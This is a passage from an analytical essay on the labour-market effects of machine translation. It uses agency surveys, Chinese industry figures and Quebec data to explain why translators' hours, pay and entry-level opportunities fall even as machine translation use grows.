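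Translators' hours fall unless demand for translation grows as fast as translators speed up. Demand hardly grew in 2023. Barbier and Munch (2026), of the French agencies' association, cite an estimate that worldwide revenue fell by 4.5% while volumes were broadly stable, which implies that the average price fell by about as much. Large customers don't seem to plan to spend much more either. In a survey of its clients for 2026, the translation company TransPerfect found that 40% expected flat budgets, although their managers wanted more output.

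But post-editing alone can't easily explain losses as large as those that agencies reported. Suppose the volume of work stays the same, agencies go from using machine translation in 40% of projects to 50%, and it saves 30% of the time on those projects. Total hours then fall from 88% of what fully human translation would need to 85%, or by about 3%. If customers get a 30% discount on those projects, revenue also falls by about 3%. The average agency in ELIS lost about twice as much in 2024. Some of the rest may be due to the economy or general price cuts, but some customers have probably stopped sending texts to agencies. Agencies blamed low post-editing rates as well as clients who outsourced less.

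The Chinese figures are consistent with this. If companies now deliver nearly 30% of tasks without human correction, those tasks create no work for editors, no matter how many tasks there are. The industry's output fell in 2025, according to the report that 樊 describes, but the report excluded technology companies that sell AI translation. Total spending on translation, including AI translation, could therefore have risen while translators earned less.

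Some specialists are doing well. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* mentions continuing demand for excellent translators at the top of the market and a healthy number of technology-related jobs. One person in the Chinese article runs a company that now focuses on medical work and charges up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Its yearly revenue, at 600,000 to 700,000 yuan, is still slightly below its pre-pandemic level. ELIS Research cites outside research reporting that companies focused on interpreting and audiovisual work were thriving in 2024. Language skills can therefore keep their value, but many translators of ordinary written texts can't easily become medical interpreters.

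On balance, cheaper translation has greatly increased the number of words people translate, but there is little sign that it has created enough paid work to make up for what translators have lost since 2022. The evidence is strongest for European freelancers and people on job platforms, and much weaker for employed translators.

### Why jobs and use move at different times

Use of machine translation can rise sharply without affecting jobs when the texts are ones nobody would have paid to translate. This has probably happened at the European Commission, where the number of language specialists has hardly changed since 2001. When machine translation replaces paid work, people are at first still employed to correct its output, which is called post-editing. The cost models predict the sharpest fall in labor only when customers stop checking the output.

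Freelancers can also lose much of their income without the loss appearing in employment statistics. Agencies can send them less work without dismissing anyone, and many freelancers will accept lower pay for a while before they change careers. In the 2025 edition of ELIS, 23% of freelancers were considering giving up freelance work, but they may not leave for years. China's translation workforce grew by 0.9% even as the industry's output fell, so average revenue per person fell. That workforce supposedly numbers 6.9 million, many times the number of full-time translators that Och's comparison implied for the whole world. It must therefore include many people who translate only occasionally, and a loss of full-time work would barely change the total.

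Salaried jobs have started to decline too. In the 2025 ELIS survey, 39% of agencies said they had reduced their staff and 11% said they had increased it. Canada's Translation Bureau, which began using METEO in 1977, has announced that it will cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

The effect on beginners may be larger than the totals show. The translators in the Chinese article say newcomers used to gain experience on cheap, simple jobs, which now go to machines or pay almost nothing, while clients want people with years of experience. In Quebec, 23 of the 48 translators in a position to supervise students said AI had made them less willing or unwilling to do so. Nearly half of the Quebec respondents had worked in translation for more than 20 years. If few beginners replace them, the number of translators could keep falling as they retire, long after customers have finished switching to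 machines.
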